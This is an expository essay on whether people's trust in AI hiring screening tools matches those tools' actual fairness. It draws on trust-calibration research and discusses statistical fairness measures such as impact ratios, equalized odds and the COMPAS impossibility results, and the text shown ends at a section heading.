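# Does Trust in a Fair-Looking Algorithm Follow Its Actual Fairness?

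## Screening tools, fairness displays and calibrated trust

A screening tool is software that scores or sorts job applicants and recommends who should advance. Employers and vendors often present these tools with signs of fairness, such as a table of audit results or a certifier's seal, which may lead people to trust the tools more. Whether that trust is justified depends on a tool's actual results for different groups of applicants.

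Engineers and psychologists who study automation ask whether people trust a machine as much as its abilities justify, while researchers who study justice in organisations ask what makes people perceive a decision as fair. Both questions apply to a screening tool with a fairness seal, since someone may trust it because its results are fair or because it looks fair.

In a hypothetical example, a company is hiring for a call centre, and 100 men and 100 women apply. Software scores each application and recommends everyone above a cut-off for interview. An applicant has to decide whether to spend an evening on the form and, if rejected, whether to contest the decision. A recruiter sees the scores and can follow or override each recommendation. The employer decides whether to buy the tool and whether to keep it, and may have to defend its results in court.

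None of these people can judge fairness from a single case. A recruiter who reads one file at a time may find every score sensible and still miss a gap between men and women that appears only across many files. So people depend on fairness displays, meaning anything they see that bears on whether the tool is fair. An audit table lists results by group at the time of the audit. A dashboard gives similar figures but updates them as applications come in. An explanation gives reasons for one applicant's score or for the way the tool works in general. A seal is a mark that the tool has passed somebody's check, and in a statement the vendor or employer describes its commitment to fair hiring. One careers page can carry several of these.

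### Putting a number on fair results

Suppose the call-centre tool recommends 60 of the 100 men and 45 of the 100 women. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants whom the tool recommends, so the rates are 60% and 45%. The impact ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most selected group:

0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75

Under the "four-fifths rule" in the US Code of Federal Regulations (2024), enforcement agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. Three more recommendations for women, 48 in total, would have brought the ratio here to exactly 0.80.

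The ratio varies more by chance when groups are small. Under the same regulation, a ratio below 0.80 may not count as adverse impact if it is based on small numbers and the gap is not statistically significant, meaning that chance could easily have produced it. If the tool recommended men and women at equal rates, a gap this wide between two groups of 100 would occur only about 3% of the time. With 20 people in each group, and 12 men and 9 women recommended, the ratio is still 0.75, but chance alone would produce such a gap about a third of the time.

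The legal force of these ratios is in doubt. *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional* (Knappenberger, 2026, Courthouse News Service) reports on an opinion in which the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel objected to guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the agency that enforces federal law against job discrimination. The office objected that they allow liability for unequal effects alone, without regard to the employer's likely intent. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines on avoiding inadvertent discrimination in hiring has gone to the White House for review.

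Whatever happens to the rule, the impact ratio still describes a tool's results. It is one of several measures, which can conflict. Substantive fairness is how fair a tool's results are by a chosen measure, regardless of what people believe about them. Perceived fairness is how fair people judge the tool or its decision to be. The call-centre tool has an impact ratio of 0.75 even if every applicant thinks it is fair.

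### What Lee and See mean by appropriate trust

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), the most influential account of how trust ought to relate to a machine's abilities, brought together research on trust between people and trust in machines. It started from failures in which people trusted machines too much or too little. Pilots who trusted the autopilot of an Airbus A320 did not take over even as it crashed the aircraft. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let a faulty navigation system take them off course for 24 hours, until the ship ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and undermined the gains the machines could have brought.

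They define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when that individual faces uncertainty and is vulnerable. The agent can be a machine or a person. Because the definition refers to the individual's own goals, one tool can merit different amounts of trust from different people. The call-centre tool may find capable staff quickly, as the recruiter wants, but pass over women who would have done the job equally well.

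Lee and See distinguish trust from reliance using a sequence from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, so other factors can also affect reliance. A recruiter with 300 files and one afternoon may follow a tool she distrusts. Another may trust the tool but override it because she trusts her own judgment more. Lee and See cite experiments in which operators with high self-confidence and low trust tended to take manual control, while operators with low self-confidence tended to leave the machine in control. A researcher who records only how often recruiters follow recommendations has therefore not measured their trust.

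Trustworthiness, finally, is a property of the machine. Lee and See plot it as "automation capability" on one axis of a graph, with trust on the other. They were mostly concerned with whether a machine works reliably. Applying their graph to hiring also requires counting fair results among the things people want from the tool. A tool with an impact ratio of 0.75 is less capable in this sense than one with 0.95, even if both pick equally productive staff.

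When people's trust in automation doesn't match its capability, they tend to make one of two mistakes, which Lee and See, following Parasuraman and Riley, call misuse and disuse. Misuse means relying on automation where its limits make reliance inappropriate. A recruiter misuses the 0.75 tool if she accepts its shortlist without question because the seal on the login page reassured her. Disuse means rejecting capabilities the automation really has. An example is a company that drops a tool with a ratio of 0.97 out of general suspicion and goes back to unaided shortlisting with a ratio of 0.70, which harms the women who apply.

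Overtrust can lead to misuse, and undertrust (which Lee and See call distrust) can lead to disuse. They distinguish three properties to describe more precisely how trust can go wrong.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and what the system can do. On a graph of trust against capability, well-calibrated trust lies along the diagonal, with overtrust above it and undertrust below. A recruiter who believes the call-centre tool treats men and women nearly alike overtrusts it.

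Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes better systems from worse ones. Suppose a recruiter tries three tools with impact ratios of 0.55, 0.75 and 0.95 and rates her trust in them at 62, 64 and 66 out of 100. She ranks them correctly, but her ratings differ so little, despite the large difference in fairness, that a slightly lower price could easily outweigh that difference when she chooses a tool. Her average rating might still be reasonable, so poor resolution can go unnoticed in a study that reports only averages.

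Specificity concerns what the trust attaches to. With high functional specificity, a person trusts or distrusts particular parts of a system. If the tool scores written applications evenly but marks women down on recorded interviews, the recruiter should trust the written scores and doubt the interview scores. A recruiter who trusts or distrusts the whole tool will be wrong about one of them. With high temporal specificity, a person's trust adjusts as the system changes. Suppose the vendor retrains the tool in March and the impact ratio drops from 0.95 to 0.75. A recruiter who still trusts it in May because of last year's record has low temporal specificity.

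### What people base trust on

Lee and See divide the information that supports trust into three kinds. Performance is what the automation does and has done. Process is how it works and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it and whether people are using it as the designers intended. Fairness displays differ in which kinds of information they give and in whether any part of them changes when the tool's results get worse.

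| Display | Basis of trust it mainly informs | If the tool becomes less fair |
|---|---|---|
| Audit table | Performance at the time of the audit | No change until the next audit |
| Dashboard | Current performance | Changes, provided it breaks results down by group |
| Explanation | Process | May not change, since the same listed factors can go with different results |
| Seal | Whatever the certifier checked | No change until the certifier withdraws it |
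| Statement | Purpose | No change |

People infer the three bases of trust from one another. An applicant who reads a warm statement about equal opportunity (purpose) may conclude that the shortlists are even (performance). People are most likely to make such inferences early on, when they have no record to go by. Lee and See describe an experiment by Muir and Moray in which operators who were given a written description of the automation's purpose began with a high level of trust in that purpose. An applicant who encounters a hiring tool only once, on a careers page, may never get past this early stage. Trust that rests on a single basis is also fragile. Trust suffers particularly badly when a manager's conduct contradicts their stated intentions, and the same might happen when an employer advertises fairness and then produces an uneven shortlist.

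People also process information in different ways. They can analyse it, as an auditor would. They can also judge by category. Lee and See give the example of an engineer, whom people trust because of the profession's training and regulation, without knowing that engineer's ability. A seal encourages the same kind of judgement because it marks the tool as certified. People also respond with feeling, which Lee and See say influences analysis more than analysis influences feeling. Lee and See conclude that making information available will not by itself produce appropriate trust. They also cite studies in which cool colours, a balanced layout or a formal photograph of an author raised trust in websites, although none of these has an obvious link to what a system can do.

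### The loop from display to reliance and back

Trust and reliance form a loop. People form beliefs about the automation from its display, and those beliefs influence how much they trust it. Trust, along with workload, self-confidence and perceived risk, influences whether they intend to rely on it, and they act on that intention if time and circumstances permit. Relying on it then gives them something new to observe, again mostly through the display.

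Initial trust or distrust can reinforce itself. People who distrust a system don't use it, so they learn little more about it and have no reason to change their minds. People who trust it highly check it less often, so their trust may keep growing despite occasional faults. Lee and See suggest that a small difference in initial trust could lead one operator to switch the automation on and another to work by hand, and that their attitudes would then diverge further. If so, a fairness display that people see before they first use a system could have a much larger effect than the information in it warrants.

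In hiring, recruiters get little feedback on a screening tool's recommendations. A recruiter who interviews only the recommended applicants never finds out how the others would have done. Most experiments on how trust responds to machine faults used faults that operators could notice, such as a malfunctioning pump, but a low selection rate for women sets off no alarm. Recruiters can observe so little directly that nearly all their evidence has to come from the display. Lee and See wrote that where direct observation is impractical, the match between trust and capability depends on what the display contains and how it is formatted.

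Their advice to designers begins "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust." They recommend showing a system's past performance and how it varies with the situation, and explaining how the system works in a way people can follow. They suggest that a simpler and less capable machine may sometimes be the better choice, if people can judge it more accurately. This advice is awkward for a vendor whose fairness page exists to win customers, because an honest page for the call-centre tool ought to make some recruiters trust the tool less.

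Lee and See based their model mainly on people who repeatedly operate the same system, in cockpits, vehicles and process plants. It therefore fits recruiters fairly well but applicants poorly, because applicants don't operate the screening tool and cannot override it. For applicants, reliance is a choice of whether to apply and whether to accept or contest the result.

### Trust for the right reason

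Calibration compares how much a person trusts a tool with how much trust the tool merits, and the two can match by luck. For example, a recruiter may trust a fair screening tool exactly as much as it merits, but only because the vendor's website looks good. Her trust doesn't depend on the tool's fairness, so it will stay the same if the tool becomes unfair.

In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020) call trust warranted when the system's trustworthiness causes it, and unwarranted otherwise. They give the example of a user who trusts a model's predictions because its interface is polished. A polished interface may well accompany a good model, since a large budget can pay for both. But if someone damaged the model and left the interface alone, this user would trust it just as much, so the trust is unwarranted. A user whose trust comes from the model's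 performance would, in principle, trust the damaged model less. Under this definition, trust is warranted if intervening to change the system's trustworthiness would change the trust.

Trust in a perfectly good system can therefore be unwarranted, although it does the person who holds it no harm, at least for now. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) makes the same distinction, noting that warranted trust should mostly be appropriate but appropriate trust need not be warranted. Distrust can also be warranted, when it comes from a system's real inability to do what people need, and Jacovi and colleagues consider such distrust desirable. By their standard, an audit table has succeeded if it leads recruiters to doubt the call-centre tool.

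They also argue that people must state explicitly what they are trusting a system to do, which they call the contract. "The tool is fair" is too vague to check, but a contract could specify that the tool will recommend women at no less than four-fifths of the rate for men. The call-centre tool does not meet that standard.

Warranted trust in such a contract can come from the tool's reasoning or from its behaviour in tests. An explanation of the reasoning helps only if the person understands how the tool really reaches its scores and already has a view about what reasoning is acceptable. An applicant who reads that "communication style" counted towards her score may not know whether that is good or bad for women. When trust rests on tests, Jacovi and colleagues observe, people are in essence trusting the evaluation. An audit table deserves trust only if the applicants in the audit resemble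 those the tool will assess later, conditions have not shifted much in the meantime, and the chosen measure reflects what the contract requires. A call-centre applicant can learn little from a table about last year's hiring of software engineers, even if its figures are accurate.

### Inferring trustworthiness from cues

Jacovi and colleagues describe what trust should depend on. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) describes how people get from a system's real properties to an opinion about them. Its trustworthiness assessment model adapts older work on how people judge one another's personalities. People cannot observe extraversion, so they infer it from cues such as colourful clothes and talkativeness. Schlicker, Baum and colleagues argue that people cannot observe trustworthiness either, and have to infer it from cues such as an accuracy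 figure, an explanation, a company logo, a certification label or the look of a page.

An accurate judgement then requires four things to go right. The recruiter and the audit table for the call-centre tool provide an example.

- Relevance: the cue has to go with the property in question. Selection rates by sex bear directly on fairness between men and women, and a well-known logo hardly does.
- Availability: people need access to the cue. If the vendor keeps the table for its own auditors, the recruiter cannot use it.
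- Detection: they have to notice it. A table behind a faint link at the foot of the page is available, but few will find it.
- Utilisation: they have to interpret it correctly and give it the right weight. A recruiter who sees 45% and 60% and thinks "both about half" has found the right cue and wasted it.

The division is useful because the remedies differ. More tables won't help a recruiter who misreads the one she has, and she can't use training in reading ratios if the vendor publishes none.

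The model also allows for disagreement about what to demand of a system. People bring their own standards, which Schlicker and colleagues compare to a checklist that each person fills in with ticks, crosses and blanks. Two people may both want "a fair system" without noticing that one means equal treatment for everybody and the other means that those who contribute more should receive more. In this model a system's actual trustworthiness is always relative to somebody's standards. An objective test of trust in a tool's fairness is still possible, because Schlicker and colleagues separate those standards from the system's characteristics, which are facts that do not depend on who is looking. An impact ratio of 0.75 is such a fact, but whether 0.75, or even 0.85, is good enough depends on a person's standards.

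Much of what people know about a tool comes from other people's assessments, which Schlicker and colleagues call secondary cues. They describe a typical chain in which designers test a system and write up the results, a certifier reads the write-up and issues a label, managers see the label and recommend the system, and their staff take note of the recommendation. Information can be lost at every stage. In one of their examples, the designer reports overall accuracy but omits other measures of error, so the certifier never sees evidence that might have mattered. This can happen without dishonesty, although people are sometimes dishonest, and Schlicker and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal. People who see a label may also assume that the tool meets their own standards, when the label shows only that it met the certifier's. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that some cues could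 carry an expiry date, which makes sense for fairness audits because both tools and applicants change.

Schlicker and colleagues distinguish accurate judgements from justified ones, which matters when assigning blame for mistakes. A judgement is accurate if it matches the facts, and justified if the person properly used the available cues. A recruiter who concludes from a correct but outdated audit table that a tool is fair may be justified but wrong, and better judgement would not have helped her. Schlicker and colleagues' model is conceptual, without experiments, and it leaves open how people weigh and combine cues.

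### Measuring whether trust fits

Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, searched more than 1,000 papers and kept 96 on trust calibration. Each study had to assess people's trust, define what the system could do, and relate the two. They excluded studies that only compared trust with and without an explanation. They point out that without information about the system's ability, nobody can judge whether a rise in trust was appropriate. Much of the research on fairness displays would have to meet the same requirement, because a ten-point rise in trust from a seal is desirable if the tool is fair and undesirable if it is unfair.

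Wischnewski and colleagues found that, even in the studies they kept, the way researchers measured calibration often limited what could be concluded from the results. Participants did their tasks online or in laboratories, never in the field. The main applications were security and safety, transport, the military, production, gaming and medicine, and hiring was not among them.

Calibrated trust is hard to study partly because researchers have defined it in different ways. Schlicker and colleagues found it defined as a match between actual and perceived trustworthiness, as a match between a system's characteristics and a person's trust, and as correct behaviour, such as accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones. Questionnaires add to the confusion by mixing trust with other concepts. One widely used scale, by Jian and colleagues, includes items on whether a system has integrity,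 whether the respondent can trust it and whether the respondent is familiar with it, though a person can trust something unfamiliar. Jacovi and colleagues argue that asking people whether they trust a model on a trivial task measures neither trust nor trustworthiness, because the respondents have nothing to lose. Online participants who imagine applying to a fictional company also have little to lose.

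The most fundamental problem is that trust is measured as a questionnaire rating and fairness as a ratio of selection rates, with no way to convert one into the other. Schlicker and colleagues make the general objection that it is unclear how a given degree of trust could correspond to a given system characteristic. For example, nobody can say whether a trust rating of 64 out of 100 is too high for a tool with an impact ratio of 0.75 without first deciding what 64 means and how much inequality is tolerable.

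### Two tests

It is easier to judge how trust should change than how high it should be. Without knowing the proper amount of trust in the call-centre tool, one can still say that people should trust it less than an otherwise identical tool with a ratio of 0.95. Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring trust, changing the system's actual trustworthiness, and measuring trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how much of it was warranted. Their example of the user with the polished interface suggests the reverse test, in which researchers alter only the interface and check whether trust changes even though the model has not.

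Applied to fairness, these procedures give two tests.

1. Trust should change when the tool's fairness changes: up when results become fairer, down when they become less fair.
2. Trust should stay the same when only the presentation changes.

An experimenter can run the fairness test and the presentation test at once by using two tools, with fairness scores of 0.95 and 0.75, and showing each on a plain page and a polished one. A recruiter who rates her trust in the fairer tool at 70 and in the less fair one at 40, whichever page she sees, passes both tests. A recruiter who rates either tool at 55 on the plain page and 75 on the polished page fails both. Neither test is enough alone, because someone who ignores displays altogether will pass the presentation test, and someone whose trust responds to every difference, including colours, can pass the fairness test.

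A recruiter can pass both tests without being fully calibrated. If her trust drops from 90 to 85 when the ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.75, it has moved in the right direction, but her resolution is poor and she may be overtrusting both tools. The tests screen out trust that has no connection with fairness. How strong that connection should be depends on what is at stake.

The presentation test also needs care, because form and content are hard to separate. Adding the number of applicants to an audit table gives people new information, and their trust may properly respond to it. A clearer layout is harder to judge, because it adds no facts but may help people notice or understand ones they had missed. If it does, their trust should rise for the fair tool and fall for the unfair one, whereas persuasion raises trust in both. Researchers cannot tell these effects apart by testing only one tool,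 which is a strong reason to vary fairness and presentation together.

A person can also fail the fairness test through no fault of their own. If the impact ratio falls from 0.95 to 0.75 but the page still shows the same seal, even a careful recruiter can't tell from the page that anything has changed.

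## What it means for a screening algorithm to be fair

Both tests depend on knowing when a tool has really become fairer. The impact ratio is one way to tell, but researchers have proposed many others. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) lists eleven. The main ones compare how a tool treats two groups, while a rival approach compares how it treats individuals.

To define them, suppose that every applicant is either qualified or unqualified for the job, and that the tool either recommends an applicant or doesn't. In the formulas below, P means "the proportion" and the vertical bar means "among", so P(recommended | qualified, A) is the proportion of group A's qualified applicants whom the tool recommends.

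Equal selection rates, which computer scientists call demographic or statistical parity, require the tool to recommend the same share of each group:

P(recommended | A) = P(recommended | B)

This is the same as an impact ratio of 1. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, object that a tool can meet the condition by choosing candidates carefully in one group and carelessly in the other. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, mention firms that interview enough minority candidates to satisfy an audit but take less care to invite the strongest ones. An employer could then cite the poor interviews as a reason not to hire from that group.

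Equal error rates take account of who is qualified. A tool makes a false negative when it passes over a qualified applicant, and a false positive when it recommends an unqualified one. Both kinds of error should be equally common in the two groups:

P(recommended | qualified, A) = P(recommended | qualified, B)

P(recommended | unqualified, A) = P(recommended | unqualified, B)

Hardt, Price and Srebro call the pair "equalized odds". The first equation alone is "equal opportunity", since it means qualified people have the same chance of being selected whatever their group.

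Equal precision starts from the tool's recommendations and asks how many are right:

P(qualified | recommended, A) = P(qualified | recommended, B)

If recommended applicants are equally likely to be qualified whichever group they belong to, a recruiter has no reason to discount a recommendation because of the applicant's group. For tools that give scores, the matching condition is that applicants with the same score are equally likely to be qualified, whatever their group. Computer scientists call this calibration, but it is unrelated to the calibration of trust, so "score calibration" is a safer name.

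Dwork and colleagues take the individual approach, which requires a tool to treat similar people similarly:

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two applicants, and d(x, y) is how much they differ for the purposes of the job, on a scale from 0 to 1. Mx and My are the tool's chances of recommending or rejecting each of them, and D is the gap between those chances. If two applicants differ by 0.1 and the tool gives one a 70% chance of a recommendation, it must give the other between 60% and 80%. An ordinary cut-off breaks this rule. If the cut-off is 70 points, an applicant with 70 is certain to pass and one with 69 is certain to fail, so the gap is 1 however alike they are.

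The hard part is choosing d, the measure of similarity. Someone has to decide, for instance, whether three years of caring for a relative resembles three years of customer service. Dwork and colleagues suggest that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might propose the measure and that the public should be able to debate it. They also prove that treating similar people similarly guarantees nearly equal selection rates only when the two groups' members are alike by that measure.

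### Leaving out race and sex

Vendors can also claim that a tool is fair because it isn't given an applicant's race or sex, but its results may still be unfair because other details can stand in for the missing ones. A career break or the name of a college, for example, may indicate an applicant's sex. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point to the literacy tests that American officials used until the 1960s to keep Black citizens from voting, although the tests never mentioned race. They also describe the Duke Power Company, which in 1955 made a high-school diploma a condition of promotion and so shut out most of its Black employees. In 1971 the US Supreme Court held that this was discriminatory whatever the company's motive, because the diploma had little to do with job performance.

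A tool can also produce fairer results by taking sex into account. The clearest evidence comes from COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In data from Broward County, Florida, more than 60% of men with a score of seven reoffended, but fewer than half of the women with that score did. Women with a seven reoffended about as often as men with a five. A judge who treated all sevens alike would be too harsh on women, which is why Wisconsin uses separate tools for men and women. *Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018) similarly reports that considering race in college admissions could make selection both more equitable and more efficient.

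The same could happen in hiring. Suppose a gap in employment predicts poor performance among men but not among women, many of whom took time off to raise children. A tool that isn't given applicants' sex will apply the same averaged penalty to everyone with a gap, which underrates the women. The law may forbid an employer to correct this by scoring men and women differently, but that doesn't make the blind tool's results any fairer. So applicants can't tell whether men and women get fair results from a statement that the tool ignores sex, or from an explanation that highlights gendered words.

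### One tool with two verdicts

Suppose 160 people from group A and 160 from group B apply for a job. Half of group A and 30% of group B are qualified. In both groups, the tool recommends 75% of the qualified applicants, and 80% of those it recommends are qualified.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 160 | 160 |
| Qualified | 80 | 48 |
| Recommended | 75 | 45 |
| Recommended and qualified | 60 | 36 |
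| Recommended but unqualified | 15 | 9 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Share of the qualified recommended | 75% | 75% |
| Share of the unqualified recommended (false positive rate) | 18.75% | 8.0% |
| Selection rate | 46.9% | 28.1% |

The tool is fair by two measures. Recommended applicants are equally likely to be qualified whichever group they belong to, and qualified applicants are equally likely to be recommended. The tool is unfair by two other measures. Its impact ratio is 0.60, far below the four-fifths threshold, and an unqualified member of group A is more than twice as likely to be recommended as an unqualified member of group B. This higher false positive rate favors group A, because a false positive in hiring benefits the applicant, whereas in a bail decision it can jail someone who would have committed no crime.

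None of this comes from careless design. An identity that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses to analyse COMPAS shows why. Write p for the share of a group that is qualified (its base rate), PPV for precision, and FPR and FNR for the false positive and false negative rates. Then:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The formula follows from counting. The tool recommends a fraction 1 − FNR of the qualified, so qualified people with a recommendation make up p × (1 − FNR) of the whole group. At a precision of 80%, one unqualified person gets a recommendation for every four qualified ones, which is the factor (1 − PPV)/PPV, or 0.2/0.8. Multiplying the two gives the unqualified people with a recommendation as a share of the whole group. Dividing by 1 − p turns that into a share of the unqualified alone. For the two groups:

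A: 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.75 = 0.1875

B: 0.3/0.7 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.75 = 0.080

Only the first factor differs. Once the base rates differ, equal precision and equal false negative rates force the false positive rates apart.

The selection rate, p × (1 − FNR)/PPV, also depends on p. Since only p differs between the groups, the impact ratio is 0.3/0.5, or 0.60. A perfect tool, which recommended all 128 qualified applicants and nobody else, would have the same ratio. Hardt and colleagues make the general objection that when base rates differ, even a perfect prediction violates a requirement of equal selection rates.

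An employer who fixes one measure could make another worse. To equalise false positive rates, the tool could recommend 21 unqualified members of group B instead of the current 9. The impact ratio would rise to 0.76, but precision in group B would fall to 63%, giving recruiters a reason to doubt the applicants recommended from that group. To equalise selection rates at group A's level, the tool would have to recommend 75 people from group B, of whom at most 48 could be qualified.

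### Why the measures conflict

The dispute over COMPAS had the same structure. In 2016 reporters at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the data that Chouldechova analysed, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool whose high-risk ratings were equally accurate for both groups had to have unequal error rates.

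Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a more general result for scores, which they treat as probabilities. They consider three conditions:

- In each group, of the people with a given score, that proportion turn out to be qualified. Of those with a score of 0.7, for example, 70% are.
- Qualified people have the same average score in both groups.
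- Unqualified people have the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the tool predicts perfectly. A short argument shows why. Let qualified people average a score of s and unqualified people a score of u, in both groups. By the first condition, a group's average score must equal its base rate, so:

p = p × s + (1 − p) × u

Suppose this holds for two different values of p. Both sides are straight lines in p, and two straight lines that meet at two points are the same line. The equation must therefore hold for every p, including 0 and 1, which gives u = 0 and s = 1. Every unqualified person scores 0 and every qualified person scores 1, so the prediction is perfect.

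The result doesn't depend on how the scores arise, so an employer can't avoid it by going back to human recruiters. An approximate version also holds. If the three conditions are nearly met, either the base rates are nearly equal or the prediction is nearly perfect, so the conflict shrinks as base rates converge. If 48% of group B were qualified, a tool with the same precision and false negative rate would have false positive rates of 18.75% for group A and 17.3% for group B, and an impact ratio of 0.96.

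Corbett-Davies and Goel see the theorem mainly as a clash between flawed criteria. They would usually estimate each person's chances as accurately as possible and apply one cut-off to everyone, set by costs and benefits. For instance, if interviewing a qualified applicant is worth four times what an interview costs, the employer should interview anyone with at least a 25% chance of being qualified. Error rates will then usually differ between groups, but they don't consider this a sign of discrimination. *New Possibilities for Fair Algorithms* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2024) proposes a compromise, a weaker condition related to score calibration that can hold alongside equalized odds even when base rates differ and predictions are imperfect.

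### The objection from disagreement

If experts cannot agree on a measure, it may seem pointless to ask whether trust matches a tool's fairness. The objection has three premises:

1. Trust can be well calibrated only if there is a fact about the tool for it to match.
2. People disagree about what makes a tool fair, and learning more about the tool doesn't end the disagreement.
3. When people disagree in this way, no fact makes one of them right.

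So there is no fact about how fair a tool is, and nobody can trust its fairness too much or too little.

The first premise follows from the definition of calibration. The second has a good deal of support. *Fairness and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes fairness as an essentially contested concept, meaning that people may share an abstract idea of it and still disagree about how to put it into practice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of the COMPAS dispute. Both sides could accept that fairness means treating like cases alike, but one side counted people as alike if they would go on to behave in the same way, and the other if they had the same score.

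Even so, some of the disagreement may come from different beliefs about the facts. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (Tong, Jung and colleagues, 2026) asked 85 people to judge imaginary systems for detecting cancer in patients of "Race A" and "Race B". Each of 28 questions could give two pieces of background: the accuracy of separate models trained on each race alone, and the amount of training data for each race. Participants then rated three final systems from 1 (most unfair) to 7 (most fair). In one question, the separate models were 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B. The first final system was 88% accurate for both races, the second was 83% accurate for both, and the third was 88% accurate for Race A and 78% for Race B.

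When the separate models were equally accurate, or when the question gave no accuracy figures, participants preferred systems that performed equally well for both races. When the separate models differed in accuracy by ten percentage points, the system that kept the gap had the highest average rating. It rated clearly higher than the system that gave both races the average accuracy, but its lead over the system that gave both the higher accuracy was less certain. Any lead over that second system is surprising, because raising the lower accuracy would have helped one race without hurting the other.

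Participants' preferences also depended on which race had more training data. They showed no clear preference among the three systems when the race with more data also had the more accurate model, but tended to favour keeping the gap in accuracy when that race had the less accurate model. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants found a gap more acceptable if it seemed to reflect a harder task, and less so if it seemed to come from uneven data collection. They also suggest anchoring, in which people judge later figures against the first ones they see. Some participants may have doubted that a joint system could do so much better for one race, though this cannot be determined from the ratings.

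Tong and colleagues recruited participants through a university's electrical engineering and computer science department, graduate dormitories and LinkedIn groups for data scientists, so most knew something about machine learning. Of the 380 people who began the survey, 186 did not finish, and the researchers excluded others for answering too quickly or inconsistently. Participants answered between November 2023 and January 2024. The statistical tests treated ratings from the same person as if they came from different people, which can make the results look more or less certain than they are.

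Applying the findings to hiring requires further caution. Participants saw accuracy figures for each race but not base rates, which Tong and colleagues thought would confuse them. Job applicants also compete for a limited number of places, whereas a more accurate cancer test for one patient takes nothing from another. And the survey measured perceived fairness, not trust. Still, the survey gives a reason to doubt part of the second premise. The same people favoured equality in one case and a gap in another, depending on what they knew. Two people who disagree about a tool may therefore share the same principles but disagree about why its results are unequal.

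The third premise is the weakest. Disagreement alone doesn't show that no answer is right, and Hedden argues that one is. On this view, score calibration may be a requirement of fairness, but none of the other statistical criteria is, because a plainly fair algorithm can violate them all. Suppose, as in Hedden's example, that everyone carries a coin marked with its true chance of landing heads, and an algorithm reads the mark and predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50%. In one room, half the coins have a 90% chance of heads and half have 10%. In another, half have 60% and half have 40%. In both rooms, the expected share of heads is half. Yet among people whose coins land tails, the algorithm wrongly predicts heads for 10% in the first room and 40% in the second. It still treats everyone fairly, since it uses the best possible information in the same way for each person.

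Critics doubt that the lesson applies to people. *People are not coins* (Hertweck 2023), a summary of a joint reply, argues that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* disputes score calibration, the one criterion that Hedden does not reject. It argues that nobody thinks a lack of calibration must amount to unfair bias in ordinary hiring, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. These exchanges show that the third premise needs its own argument, though they don't prove that there is a fact about fairness.

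Even if one measure of fairness is the right one, there is still the more modest objection that researchers cannot compare trust with it until they know which one it is.

### Calibrating trust to a named measure

The usual reply is to name the measure of fairness that the tool is trusted to meet, as in the explicit contract that Jacovi and colleagues call for. A recruiter can then trust the tool too much or too little on that measure, regardless of what fairness requires. In the worked example, a recruiter would be right to trust the tool to be equally precise for both groups but wrong to trust it to select them at similar rates.

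The reply is sound, but it has consequences for research. If the vendor replaces the tool with the version that equalises false positive rates, the impact ratio improves from 0.60 to 0.76, but precision in group B falls from 80% to 63%. Trust should then rise if the named measure is selection rates or false positive rates, and fall if it is equal precision. A study that asks only whether people trust the "fairer" tool more has no correct answer to compare their answers with. Researchers have to choose the measure before they see the results and make sure participants judge the tool by the same one.

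The chosen measure may also not be the one that matters to the person whose trust is in question. A recruiter may care most about precision. A qualified applicant from group B has more reason to care about her chance of being recommended, and a regulator may look first at selection rates. Someone can trust a tool as much as its precision warrants and still be wrong to think it fair.

The data may also be wrong. Chouldechova warns that records of reoffending miss the many offenders whom police never identify, and that a fairness check may mislead if police catch one group more often. In hiring, "qualified" often means that supervisors rated similar staff highly. Suppose supervisors in the worked example underrated group B, and 80 of its applicants could do the job, not 48. The tool recommends only 45 people from group B, so it selects at most 56% of the group's qualified applicants, compared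 with 75% in group A. An audit based on the supervisors' ratings would still show 75% for both groups.

Group statistics also don't show how a tool reached its results. Hardt and colleagues construct two situations in which scores, groups and outcomes are distributed identically. In one, the most accurate score combines an applicant's record with a detail, such as the language spoken at home, that helps only because it indicates the applicant's group. In the other, the most accurate score uses income alone, which directly affects whether the applicant will repay a loan. Only the first looks like profiling, but selection rates, error rates and precision are the same in both, so they can't be used to tell the two situations apart.

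Lindermayr, Cerrato and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Formal and Perceived Fairness*, note that formal statistical measures leave out some of what people want from a fair decision, including respectful treatment, adequate explanation and the right to contest the outcome. Their framework is at an early stage and has no data yet, but they expect that a tool can meet every formal requirement and still seem unjust to applicants.

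## Why people perceive a decision as fair

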